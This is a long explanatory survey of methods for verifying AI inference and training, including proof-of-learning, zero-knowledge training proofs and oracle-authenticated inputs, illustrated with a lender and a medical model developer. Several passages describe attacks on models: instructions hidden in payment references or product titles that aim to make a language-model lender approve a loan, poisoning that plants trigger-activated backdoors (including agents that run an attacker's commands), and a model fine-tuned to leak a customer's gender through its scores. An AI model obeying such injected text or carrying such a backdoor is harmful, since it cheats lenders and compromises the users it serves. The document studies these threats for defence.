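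When the host used the right settings, none of 392,928 honest operations from two small models exceeded the rounding limits. With the default settings of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 rows of results in one test exceeded them, so an honest host would have failed. Changing the settings reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7 per cent.

Song also tried 13 kinds of cheating, including 4-bit weights, skipped layers and an altered hidden prompt, and the checker rejected them all. Song is an independent researcher, and all these results are self-reported in a preprint from November 2026. The code is public. A computer has checked much of the mathematics, but it has not checked that the running program matches the mathematics.

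Proving a reply takes 100 times as much computing as producing it, so no host would prove every reply. Song suggests proving at most 1 per cent of replies, chosen at random after the host has committed to them. Proving 1 per cent would still roughly double the computing bill. At that rate, a host that used a cheaper model for 500 of PrivaLoan's applicants would have a 0.7 per cent chance of escaping every audit, but a host that falsified one applicant's decision would have a 99 per cent chance.

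## What can be proved about how a model was trained

A host can prove that committed weights produced an answer without showing where those weights came from. Their origin matters to a hospital that buys MediModels' model and to a regulator who suspects that PrivaLoan trained model M on forbidden data.

Training is harder to check than a single answer. In each step, the developer runs the model on a batch of data, measures its error (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss:

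W_t = W_{t−1} − η · ∇L(W_{t−1}).

Here ∇L, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Even a small research model can take 18,000 steps, and large ones train on many machines at once. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, and rounding differences grow from step to step, so two runs of the same procedure on the same data usually end with different weights, even when nobody cheats. The dispute is over whether any record a developer could practically keep would show that particular weights came from particular data and a particular procedure.

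### Proof-of-learning

The simplest record is a log of the training run, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted to help an owner whose model was stolen prove that she had trained it, and to help a company that splits a training job among workers it doesn't trust.

1. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and notes which data went into each batch.
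2. The checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps, and gets her own version of the next checkpoint.
3. She measures the distance between her version and the developer's, and accepts that stretch if the distance is below a threshold δ.

The threshold allows for rounding differences between machines. To save work, the verifier repeats only the stretches of training where the weights moved furthest, because a forged record is likely to contain suspiciously large jumps.

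Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training. A thief who had only the finished weights would have to run gradient descent backwards to find a plausible history, and in their analysis this was no easier than running it forwards. They tested several ways of forging a record but didn't formally prove that the check was secure.

### Records that pass without the training

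Five months later, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed the claim. They reported that someone with the finished model and the training data could forge a record that would pass verification, using much less computation than the original took. The forger slightly alters the data so that training on it seems to lead to weights chosen in advance.

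Congyu Fang and all seven designers of proof-of-learning then examined these attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), and partly defended the original scheme. Nobody had demonstrated one of the attacks, and neither team could make it work. Another worked only when the checker's settings were loose. On CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, the attackers had assumed that the checker compared weights every 100 steps and accepted a 10 per cent difference. The checker chooses those settings, and the attack failed when Fang and colleagues made both about ten times stricter.

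But Fang and colleagues also found new attacks, which worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation that earlier ones did. They traced the weakness to three assumptions. The checker has to tolerate some noise, but nobody has a model of that noise precise enough to set the threshold well, so a forger can hide false steps within the tolerance. A forger who knows that the checker repeats only the largest steps can also control which steps are largest. And nobody has proved that having the finished weights doesn't make it easier to find a plausible history.

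*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) identifies a related problem, which is that more than one record may pass the check. The check reduces all of a model's weights to a single distance, so several different checkpoints can pass.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can make proof-of-learning provably secure without a better theory of how deep networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists scalable and secure versions as unsolved. Fang and colleagues' most promising remedy is to have developers commit in advance to things such as the dataset, which gives a forger less freedom to invent a training history.

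### Tying the record to the data

Proof-of-learning is meant to stop a thief who does less computation than the original developer. A regulator faces a harder opponent, because PrivaLoan did train M and might be willing to do even more computation to hide which data it used.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) took on that opponent in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer hands over its data, code and checkpoints, and the checker applies several tests. One test makes it hard to find a second dataset that fits the same record. For data d₁ to d_a, the developer must compute the random seed as

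s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ r),

where H is a hash function and r is a number the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one record changes the whole order, so checkpoints that match the declared order are evidence for that exact dataset. The developer also can't design data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the data before it knows what the weights will be at each step. Without such a rule, it could simply declare that the "random" starting weights were the finished ones.

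A second test looks for a temporary drop in a model's loss on data it has just been trained on. Choi and colleagues define a record's memorisation as the model's average loss on unseen data minus its loss on that record. If the loss averages 3.2 on unseen text and is 3.0 on one document, the document's memorisation is 0.2. In their experiments, memorisation peaked on average at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the data and then declined, a pattern that invented checkpoints don't show.

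The test can also estimate how much declared data a developer skipped. The checker measures how much memorisation of each unseen record rises between two checkpoints, and finds the level below which 10 per cent of these records fall. Suppose only 1 per cent of the records the model trained on fall below that level. If the developer skips half the declared records, the share of declared records below it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 per cent. Dividing this by 10 per cent gives 0.55, an upper limit on the share skipped that is close to the true value of 0.5.

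Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion. Because they sampled only 1 per cent of the data, the new tests took 1.3 per cent as much computation as training. The tests caught the published attacks on proof-of-learning that the seed rule didn't already exclude, including one that joins the start of one training run to the end of another.

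Data that the developer doesn't declare is much harder to detect, because the checker can't test for records she doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added either web text or a smaller amount of computer code to one stretch of the training run. The memorisation test didn't detect the addition in either case. But the weights moved further than usual in that stretch, and repeating the stretch revealed the addition.

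A careful developer could add a modest amount of data to a few stretches, or train on less of the declared data there so that the weights moved a normal distance. If it did this in two of 1,000 stretches and the checker repeated 20 at random, she would have only about a 4 per cent chance of picking one of them. Choi and colleagues accept that their tests can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), since both may need little data, so the tests miss much of what matters to PrivaLoan's regulator.

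The tests also don't cover reinforcement learning. The model learns from attempts it generates during the run, so the data needed to fix the seed doesn't exist when the run starts.

### Removing the noise

If honest runs gave identical weights, the checker wouldn't need a threshold that a forger could stay within. Verde makes the weights identical by having every GPU add numbers in the same order. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, let GPUs add in any order and correct the results afterwards.

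The developer and an auditor both compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most of the tiny differences between their results. A difference survives if the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 6.4999 becomes 6 and 6.5001 becomes 7. So the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

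Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. If the developer rounded 7.0001 down to 7 and the auditor had 6.9999, rounding down would give her 6. So the developer records a rounding direction only when the unrounded result is far enough from the rounded value.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU when training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning GPT-2, which had 117 million. The method needed less than 1/140 of the storage that proof-of-learning would need to compare weights at every step. If the final weights don't match, a dispute search like Verde's finds the step where the runs first diverged.

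An exact rerun would expose even one undeclared record if a rule like Choi and colleagues' also fixes the starting weights. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run and see all the data. Most GPUs are also much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at the 16-bit arithmetic that developers use for large models. The method is better suited to a client who paid somebody else to fine-tune a small model than to a regulator checking a large one.

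### Proving one training step

A zero-knowledge proof could convince the regulator without showing her the data or making her repeat the run. The developer has to prove three things about each training step. A simple case is a model with one weight, w = 3, which predicts y as w times x and trains on a single example with x = 2 and y = 10.

1. **Forward pass:** the prediction is 3 × 2 = 6, so the error is −4 and the loss, its square, is 16.
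2. **Backward pass:** the gradient is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16.
3. **Update:** with η = 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8.

The developer commits to the example and to both weights, then proves that these equations hold. The new weight predicts 7.6, which is closer to 10.

In a real network, each layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the backward pass computes XᵀG to update the weights and GWᵀ to pass the gradient to the previous layer. The prover can use sumcheck for all three products, but a training step has about three times as many matrix products as running the model once.

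A step proof on its own shows only that one committed model led to another. The developer has to link the steps so that it can't leave one out or insert another. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does this with a chain of hashes:

h_{t+1} = H(h_t ‖ H(Δ_t) ‖ η_t ‖ meta_t),

where Δ_t is the change to the weights and meta_t includes the step number and a commitment to the batch. Each step's proof also covers the optimiser's state (running averages of past gradients), because a developer who could alter that state could steer later steps.

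Thousands of separate proofs would be tedious to store and check. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* repeatedly merges proofs in pairs, so 1,024 step proofs become one after ten rounds. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), combines each new proof with the previous one during training. The proof after step t shows that step t was correct and that a valid proof exists for all the earlier steps. The final proof is no longer than the first, and the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how many steps to run.

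### How long the proofs take

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives early measurements for logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The training data had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The prover needed close to an hour for the work that depended only on the data and under 10 minutes for the work that also depended on the model. Checking the second part took under half a minute.

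Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier, with a batch of 16 images. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lists three figures for Kaizen, apparently 882 seconds to make the proof, 130 milliseconds to check it and 1.63 megabytes for its size. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for the same task, possibly from an earlier version of Kaizen. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey, reports that Kaizen's prover is 43 times as fast as more general systems for folding proofs and uses 224 times less memory. At 882 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps would still take 102 days.

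Later systems keep proofs for language models manageable by covering only fine-tuning. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The times for VeriLoRA, a 2026 system, come from Xia and colleagues.

| System | What it trains | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression on 262,144 records | under 10 minutes, after about an hour of preparation |
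| Kaizen | VGG-11, 16 images per step | 882 s per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapter for a language model of unstated size | 16.8 to 31.2 s per step |
| VeriLoRA | Adapters for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 s per step |

VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training steps they cover. This is bearable for a short job. If MediModels fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps, the proofs would take about three days on one data-centre GPU. Proving a single step for a 7-billion-parameter model also allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The job fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because VeriLoRA works through the layers one at a time.

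A thousandfold increase rules out proving a large model's original training. An adapter proof takes the frozen weights as given, so the hospital would learn how MediModels adapted a model but not what data someone else originally trained it on.

### Proving how PrivaLoan trained its trees

If M is a set of decision trees, PrivaLoan could prove all of M's training. XGBoost is a popular program that builds such trees one after another, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a committed set of trees is XGBoost's output on a committed dataset.

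Repeating the training inside a proof would be slow because the prover would have to sort borrowers into branches without revealing which went where. *ZKBoost* instead runs every borrower through the finished trees, records where each one ends up, and works backwards to confirm that XGBoost would have built the same trees. Most of this work can be done on many trees at once, whereas XGBoost has to finish one tree before starting the next.

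Suppose a fifth of PrivaLoan's past borrowers defaulted. Before the first tree, every borrower has the score ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, which corresponds to a 20 per cent risk. Now take a branch that ends with ten borrowers, five of whom defaulted. Each defaulter contributes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 to a total G, and each of the others contributes 0.2, so G = −3. A second total, H, adds up 0.2 × 0.8 for each borrower and comes to 1.6. With the usual correction of 1 in the denominator, the branch's value should be

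G/(H + 1) = −3/2.6 = −1.154.

With a learning rate of 0.1, XGBoost subtracts a tenth of this value from the score, which raises the predicted risk from 20 to about 22 per cent. The proof confirms that every such value is correct and that each tree split the borrowers at the best available point.

The system uses fixed-point numbers, and its accuracy stayed within 1 per cent of ordinary XGBoost's on three datasets, including one on credit defaults. No earlier system covers XGBoost in full, so Melissaris and colleagues compared a simpler version, for random forests, with an older system called Sparrow. Their version was three to six times as fast. It also hides the shape of the trees and closes gaps that let a dishonest prover cheat by making numbers overflow.

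PrivaLoan and the regulator have to carry out the proof together. Like a DECO session, it convinces only the party that took part, so the regulator couldn't pass it on to a court as evidence.

### Proving one property instead of every step

Proving every training step takes more computation as training gets longer. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that this is unavoidable for a prover who follows the training from start to finish, and they propose a different approach. For a simple model such as logistic regression, a prover could in principle skip the history and show only that the gradient at the final weights is nearly zero. That would show that the weights are close to the best possible, because the loss has no false low points where training could get stuck.

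The loss of a large network has many local minima, so *zkLLMPoT* proves a weaker claim, that a finished model achieves a certain loss on a given text. The developer commits to the model, an auditor picks the text, and the developer then proves the loss. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. Xia and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using 512 tokens of text, though these times cover only some of the model's operations. Checking the proof takes under half a second.

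Although its name includes "proof of training", this proof shows only how well a model performs. A stolen model would pass, and so would one trained on forbidden data. The proof would help a customer who paid for a well-trained model and fears she received a half-trained one.

ZkAudit lets auditors choose their questions after training, which helps a regulator who learns of a problem a year later. The developer first commits to the dataset and the weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later ask for any function of the two, such as the number of records from a certain source, and the developer proves the answer without revealing either. Confidential-PROFITT is narrower and proves that the training of decision trees obeyed a fairness rule, while keeping the trees and the data secret.

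Alice might prefer a proof of differential privacy. The standard method shortens each record's gradient to a fixed maximum length and then adds random noise, so that no single patient can affect the model much. With a maximum length of 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). VeriDP proves that the developer shortened the gradients and added the noise at every step. Xia and colleagues report that it takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million parameters. At that rate, one pass through 10,000 patients' records would take between about one hour and one day. The proof also has to prevent MediModels from choosing the noise, because carefully chosen noise would not protect patients.

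Developers often finish training a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that the first can learn to produce better ones. Substituting a cheaper or altered reward model would change what the first model learns. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) prove that a score came from a committed reward model and tie the proof to the particular request. When they wrapped an ordinary inference proof for use on a blockchain and then swapped details such as which request it belonged to, the proof still passed.

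For reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a proof took 50 to 206 seconds to make and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Proving the scores of 100,000 answers at 50 seconds each would take 58 days, so a developer would have to prove only a sample. The integer version also ranked two answers differently from the original in 1 to 6.5 per cent of cases. The proof doesn't cover the conversion of text into numbers before the model runs, and Liao and colleagues don't claim it shows that a reward model is unbiased or well trained.

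### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a valid proof of every training step covers only the data that the developer committed to. If training began from an existing model, the new model inherits what that model had learned, and the proof doesn't cover it. PrivaLoan could also use undeclared data indirectly, by training a private model on forbidden records, having it label a clean set of applications, and then giving a valid proof that it trained M on those labels.

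The committed data can be harmful. A commitment hides the data, so the regulator needs further evidence of what it contains. The developer could prove that every record belongs to an approved collection whose owner has published a commitment to it. An oracle could show which website a record came from, but authentic records can still be poisoned.

The proof covers a training run but not the choices the developer made before it. A developer can train 100 models with different random seeds and prove only the one that does best on a fairness test. Choi and colleagues let developers pick the number r so that they can run several experiments, and since r has 32 bits, each dataset has over four billion possible seeds. A rule that developers must register each run before it starts would help more than a better proof. *ZKBoost* avoids the seed problem because the same data and settings always give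 the same trees, but PrivaLoan could still leave inconvenient borrowers out of the data before committing to it.

The weights in the training proof may not be the ones in use, so the hospital has to compare the commitment in that proof with the one in the proof of each diagnosis. The commitments will differ if MediModels has since compressed the weights, or if one proof uses an integer version of them. In either case, the company also has to prove the conversion. In PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues treat compression as an operation with its own attestation, so hardware can attest to that step with little overhead.

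### Regulators and treaty inspectors

Besides asking for proofs, a domestic regulator can interview PrivaLoan's staff, order the company to hand over its records, and fine it if it lies. With those powers, she may need only a log of the training run and a repeat of a few stretches of it, because Choi and colleagues' methods are meant for a developer that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. For tree models, she could ask for a proof like *ZKBoost*'s and avoid holding the borrowers' data.

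An inspector checking another country's laboratories has fewer powers and a more determined opponent. Choi and colleagues also considered this case, since countries that build AI systems of military importance may not trust each other's claims. The inspecting government can't repeat every training run in full, because it would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Even repeating selected stretches may be difficult if the developer uses chips that the inspector can't buy. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could then repeat the chosen stretch itself, saving checkpoints closer together until the segments between them are small enough for the inspector to check.

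Secrecy is the other obstacle, because no government would let a rival copy its best model. Choi and colleagues propose that the developer disclose only hashes at first, and later load the data and weights onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The remaining problem is how to build such a cluster. Attested hardware would help only if the inspector trusted the chipmaker and could rule out tampering by the machines' owner.

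Proof-of-learning shows that somebody did at least a certain amount of training, which helps an owner or a paying customer. A treaty would probably limit training, so its inspectors would need to know that a country did no more than it declared. Even a sound proof of one run cannot reveal a second run in another building. To rule out a second run, inspectors would have to know how many suitable chips the country has, where they are, and whether the declared runs account for the time those chips were working.

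## Whether authenticated data stops forged and adversarial inputs

Proof of where data came from may also protect the model that uses it. Juels and Koushanfar argue that if a model accepts only documents that come unaltered from approved sites, a user can't submit a forged one. They add that the user also has less freedom to craft an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer.

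In an example from the survey that Juels co-edited in 2026, Bob doesn't qualify for a loan, so he adds hidden text to a PDF of his bank statement. A loan officer who opens the file sees nothing unusual, but the model reads inflated figures and approves him. A prop prevents this, because any change Bob makes to the bank's reply invalidates the proof.

The best argument for restricting the inputs is that researchers have broken one alternative defence after another. The most robust alternative so far, adversarial training, retrains the model on examples of attacks. This takes a lot of computing and often fails against new kinds of attack. Restricting the inputs works with any model PrivaLoan uses, and PrivaLoan can still train the model to resist attacks.

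Authenticated data stops forged inputs as long as the oracle and the commitments are secure, but whether it stops adversarial examples depends on how much of an authentic page the user can write.

### What Bob controls on his own statement

A bank's server sends back whatever its customers have typed, with a valid tag. Bob also decides when money moves and where it goes.

| Part of the statement | Who determines it | What Bob can still do |
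|---|---|---|
| Account holder's name | The bank | Use somebody else's login |
| Fees and interest | The bank | Little, except by changing how he uses the account |
| Closing balance | The bank, from real payments | Borrow money for a day |
| Total deposits | The bank, from real payments | Move the same money back and forth |
| Names of payees | Often the customer | Enter a misleading name |
| Payment references | Whoever sends the payment | Write anything that fits |

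Suppose Bob has 1,000 in one of his two bank accounts and moves it to the other and back ten times in a month. The first account's statement now shows 10,000 in deposits, although he has earned nothing. PrivaLoan could cancel out the transfers if it saw both accounts, but an oracle authenticates only the pages that Bob chooses to fetch. Counting only deposits from an employer's known account would be safer than relying on the reference "salary", which a friend could put on a payment to Bob.

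Payment references are more dangerous if M is a language model, because it may follow instructions in the text it reads. Bob could send himself one cent and write an instruction to approve the loan in the reference. DECO's check that text comes from the right part of the page doesn't prevent this, because the instruction really is in the reference field.

PrivaLoan could require a filter that keeps only dates, amounts and account numbers. That would stop the instructions from reaching M, but it would also remove payee names and references, which help to distinguish rent from gambling.

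### Attacks that only change what an applicant can change

Restricting an attacker to realistic changes makes credit models harder to fool. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested this on nearly 400,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. They measured each model by the chance that it ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted. That chance was about 0.90 without an attack and fell to between 0.74 and 0.78 under attacks that could alter any feature. It stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 when attacks of the same strength could alter only six features, including income, card debt and the purpose of the loan.

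The restricted attacks still had some effect. Among about 62,600 applicants, one attack cut the number that a simple model marked as likely defaulters from 17,232 to 15,947.

Authentication should leave Bob even less room to change his numbers than this test did. Applicants could misreport all six features, but with an oracle, Bob would have to pay off his card debt to show a lower balance. No website can confirm what he wants the loan for, however. The test may also have allowed some unrealistic changes, because the strongest attacks could move each number by a tenth of its range, and the raw data include an income of $8.7 million. Unless the researchers removed such borrowers when they cleaned the data, an applicant could have added hundreds of thousands of dollars to his income.

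Adversarial training raised the scores on attacked data to as much as 0.98, compared with 0.90 on clean data. Resisting an attack shouldn't make a model score higher on attacked data than on clean data, so the models had probably learned to recognise traces of the attack. The training gave poor protection against random corruption of the data.

Many studies of attacks on tabular data don't account for what an attacker could really do. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that 33 of 53 studies considered which features an attacker can change. Only 13 also required each value to be valid and the features to be consistent with one another. According to *CaFA* (2025), earlier researchers had little success with attacks under such constraints and concluded that the constraints make models more robust. But they may have had little success only because their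 methods of searching for attacks were weak.

The monetary cost of a change is a better measure of what Bob can do than its size. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) models attackers who have a budget and compare the cost of each change with what they would gain. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment that measured such costs directly in Kenya, where many lenders score applicants by how they use their phones. The researchers gave 1,557 people an app that imitated such a lender, estimated what it cost them to change the behaviour it scored, and designed decision rules that allow for this. An oracle would not have helped, because a person who makes extra calls to raise a score still produces authentic phone records.

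Measuring how much freedom attackers keep when inputs come from authenticated sources is listed as an open research question in the survey that Juels co-edited. According to the survey, the answer will differ for each application, and nobody has settled how to test such a measure.

### πCreds: one attestation for the source and the model

Juels and Koushanfar have since helped build *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026), a system that allows a first test. It uses a language model to issue credentials, which are signed claims about a person or a program. The oracle and the model run in the same TEE.

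1. The designer fixes the model, the prompt, the approved sites, and what each credential will reveal about its sources.
2. Bob's app checks an attestation, then sends his login tokens encrypted with a key that the TEE created.
3. The program fetches his data, inserts it into the prompt and runs the model.
4. The program signs the answer, the prompt, the list of sources and Bob's public key, which lets a checker detect a copied credential.

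One attestation covers both the data fetching and the model, so Bob doesn't need a shared commitment to join two proofs. The prompt is in ordinary language, so a borrower can read what the credential claims, which he couldn't do with a zero-knowledge circuit. But the TEE handles his login tokens. The prototype runs on Google's cloud with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, and Google rather than Intel signs the attestation. The checker also relies on Google's build service to show that the program matches the published code.

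The paper's sample credential certifies that a person has had stable employment for over a year. It draws on bank transactions and on a search of the person's Gmail for "payroll". The bank data comes from Plaid, a company that collects records from banks, so the credential proves what Plaid sent, not what the bank sent. The e-mails are even weaker evidence, because anyone can send the person a message about payroll and Gmail will deliver it to the TEE unaltered.

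Other proposed credentials cover creditworthiness, language fluency, management of a chronic illness, and expertise in a type of product. The system can also certify software whose code is secret. A company submits its code to the TEE, the model reviews it, and the credential contains the findings and the code's hash. Customers then check that the service they use attests to the same hash. In a small demonstration, the model reviewed a web server's code and found a password-like key and a flaw that would let attackers send commands to the server's database.

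Breckenridge and colleagues don't report how long a credential takes to issue or what it costs. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the benchmarks described earlier, confidential mode slowed models of about that size by 3 to 15 per cent on an H100.

Accuracy is a bigger concern for a lender. When the best small model guessed people's income from 50 Amazon purchases, it was off by an average of 1.63 brackets on a six-bracket scale. A different small model was best at finding the highest price in a list of 50 purchases, but it was right 83 per cent of the time. An ordinary program would never get this wrong, so PrivaLoan should use ordinary code for anything that code can calculate.

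### Buying a different score

The test against manipulation used a credential that rates a person's familiarity with electronics from 1 to 10, based on Amazon purchases. The attacker can add purchases to a history x but can't delete any. He looks for a new history x̂ such that

c(x, x̂) ≤ ε and f(x̂) ∉ f\*(x̂),

where c is the cost of the extra purchases, ε is his budget, f is the model and f\* gives the set of acceptable answers. The second condition applies f\* to the new history, so a person who buys equipment and earns a higher rating honestly doesn't count as an attacker.

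No objective rating exists, so Breckenridge and colleagues used the answers of three leading models as the reference, although those answers often differed by a point or two. Their attack starts with the cheapest item on a list, tries replacing it with others, and keeps each change that moves the model's rating further from the reference. Every item cost at least $10 because the program ignores smaller purchases.

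| Attack | Average distance from the reference |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 points |
| $20 of purchases | 1.24 points |
| $100 of purchases | 1.75 points |

An attacker who could insert any text moved the score as far as he liked for free, so authentication does limit the attack. But most of the effect costs only $20, and Breckenridge and colleagues warn that a better search would probably do more damage.

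The distances include movement in either direction, so they don't show how far an applicant could raise his score. The cost figure may also be too high, because a buyer can return or resell the goods. The test assumes that he can buy only items that someone already sells, but many marketplaces let anyone list a product and write its title. Bob could list a cable whose title contains instructions to the model, then buy it from himself.

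PrivaLoan would need much better protection than a review site, since having to spend $100 won't deter someone who wants to borrow $20,000. It should rely on facts that are expensive to fake, such as two years of wages from a known employer. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest ignoring recent transactions, so that an attacker has to plan ahead, and averaging several models. A larger model might also resist attacks better, but they haven't tested these measures.

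### Poisoned records from real accounts

An attacker can also corrupt a model while it trains, and may need very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

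The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data, and the same was true in fine-tuning. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor.

Poisoned data can do more harm than making a model produce gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the original training data to make AI agents run an attacker's commands on the user's machine when given a trigger. After ordinary further training on clean data, an agent with 4 billion parameters still obeyed the trigger about 92 per cent of the time. The attack had some effect even when only 0.0005 per cent of the data was poisoned.

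Both experiments imitate attacks through the public web, where anyone can post. An oracle would help little if MediModels collected e-mails or forum posts from behind a login, because one person with a real account could write 250 of them in an afternoon. Hospital records are a better source because clinicians write most of them, but patients' descriptions of their symptoms, questionnaire answers and portal messages can also end up in an authentic record.

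Limiting each patient to one record would make poisoning harder, because an attacker might then need hundreds of accomplices. The figure of 250 comes from language models, though, and poisoning a small diagnostic model might take more or fewer records. If MediModels finds a poisoned record after an attack, it can also use proof of origin to look for others from the same source and retrain without them.

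### Limiting questions to protect a model

PrivaLoan may also worry about model extraction, in which someone copies M by sending it many inputs and studying the answers. The survey that Juels co-edited cites an estimate that stealing one layer of an older OpenAI model would cost $8,000 in queries. Services limit how much each customer can query a model, but one attacker can open many accounts.

The survey proposes that PrivaLoan use a prop to accept only authentic financial documents, which stops an attacker from sending thousands of specially designed inputs. The prop can also use the name on the bank account to limit each person's queries, and cryptography can enforce the limit without showing PrivaLoan who is asking.

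Neither measure does much for a simple model that reveals its exact score. Suppose M is a logistic regression with 20 inputs. The score gives the attacker the value of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b,

which contains 21 unknown numbers. Twenty-one different sets of inputs are normally enough to solve for all of them. If PrivaLoan allows three queries per person, seven friends who share their statements and scores could copy the model. Real statements work as well as invented ones, provided that they differ enough. PrivaLoan would protect M better by returning only a yes or a no, because each answer would then reveal at most one bit.

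The limits should work better for large models, which take far more queries to copy. But a general chatbot can't require every prompt to come from an authenticated source such as a bank. The limits also don't help when M runs on Bob's phone, because he already has a copy of the model.

### What answers and finished models reveal

The finished model can reveal Alice's record even if the record stayed secret during training, so MediModels would also have to attest that it used differential privacy, which makes the model less accurate. If MediModels published only the number of patients with a certain disease, with ε = 0.1, the standard method would add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, or 10 patients. That hardly matters if 3,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, but it makes the published number nearly useless if only 12 do. Training a model with differential privacy requires noise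 at every step, so the records that differ most from the others lose the most influence, and these may be the most useful to a diagnostic model. A larger ε preserves more accuracy but protects Alice less.

A model's answers can also leak information, sometimes by design. Breckenridge and colleagues studied a company that fine-tunes the model to hide a secret about the customer in the last digit of a score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and ends in 5 for men and 0 for women. Since this changes each score by at most 5 points, neither the customer nor someone who reads the training data is likely to notice.

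In the researchers' test, the company could then guess a customer's gender correctly 55 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It could not reliably tell who had bought a particular toy. When they let the model ignore the true score and output only the secret, the gender guesses were 97 to 100 per cent correct. Having to give a plausible score therefore blocked most of the leak, although a company that scored the same person many times could learn more.

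Text can hide much more information, and the sample employment credential includes a sentence of evidence. The safest remedy is to remove a field before it reaches the model, because the model can't output data it never received.

### Permission and payment

Even if Alice consents, she may not have the right to share everything in her record. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to take their personal data elsewhere, but only data they provided to an organisation, and only when the organisation processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. The right doesn't clearly cover data the organisation inferred, such as a bank's internal credit score. Exercising the right also must not harm the rights of others.

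That last condition matters because private records are rarely about only one person. Bob's statement names his landlord and the friends he pays, Alice's health record may describe her mother's illness, and an e-mail account is full of other people's messages. None of these people agreed to help train a model. A filter can remove their names, but removing a family history of disease would also remove data that MediModels wants.

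Some sites' terms forbid users to export data or pass it on. Juels and Koushanfar suggest that proof of the source could help developers enforce these terms. A developer could refuse data from any site that forbids export. An oracle can work without a site's cooperation, but it can't give Alice the legal right to share the site's data. A site can also resist by blocking logins from the cloud companies that host TEEs.

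People who sell their data by handing over a file lose control of its price. Data costs almost nothing to copy and many people can use it at once, as Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Data Markets*. It can also be worth less to a company once a competitor has it. With a prop, MediModels can train on Alice's record without holding a copy, so she can charge for each use. Vana, a platform that pools people's exported data, already processes it inside TEEs and passes 80 per cent of the fees to contributors.

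Payment also gives people a reason to manufacture authentic data. If a company paid for every genuine e-mail, someone could generate thousands of messages with a language model and send them to himself, and an oracle would authenticate each one. The company should pay according to how much the data improves its model, which a TEE can measure before the sale without showing the data to the buyer.
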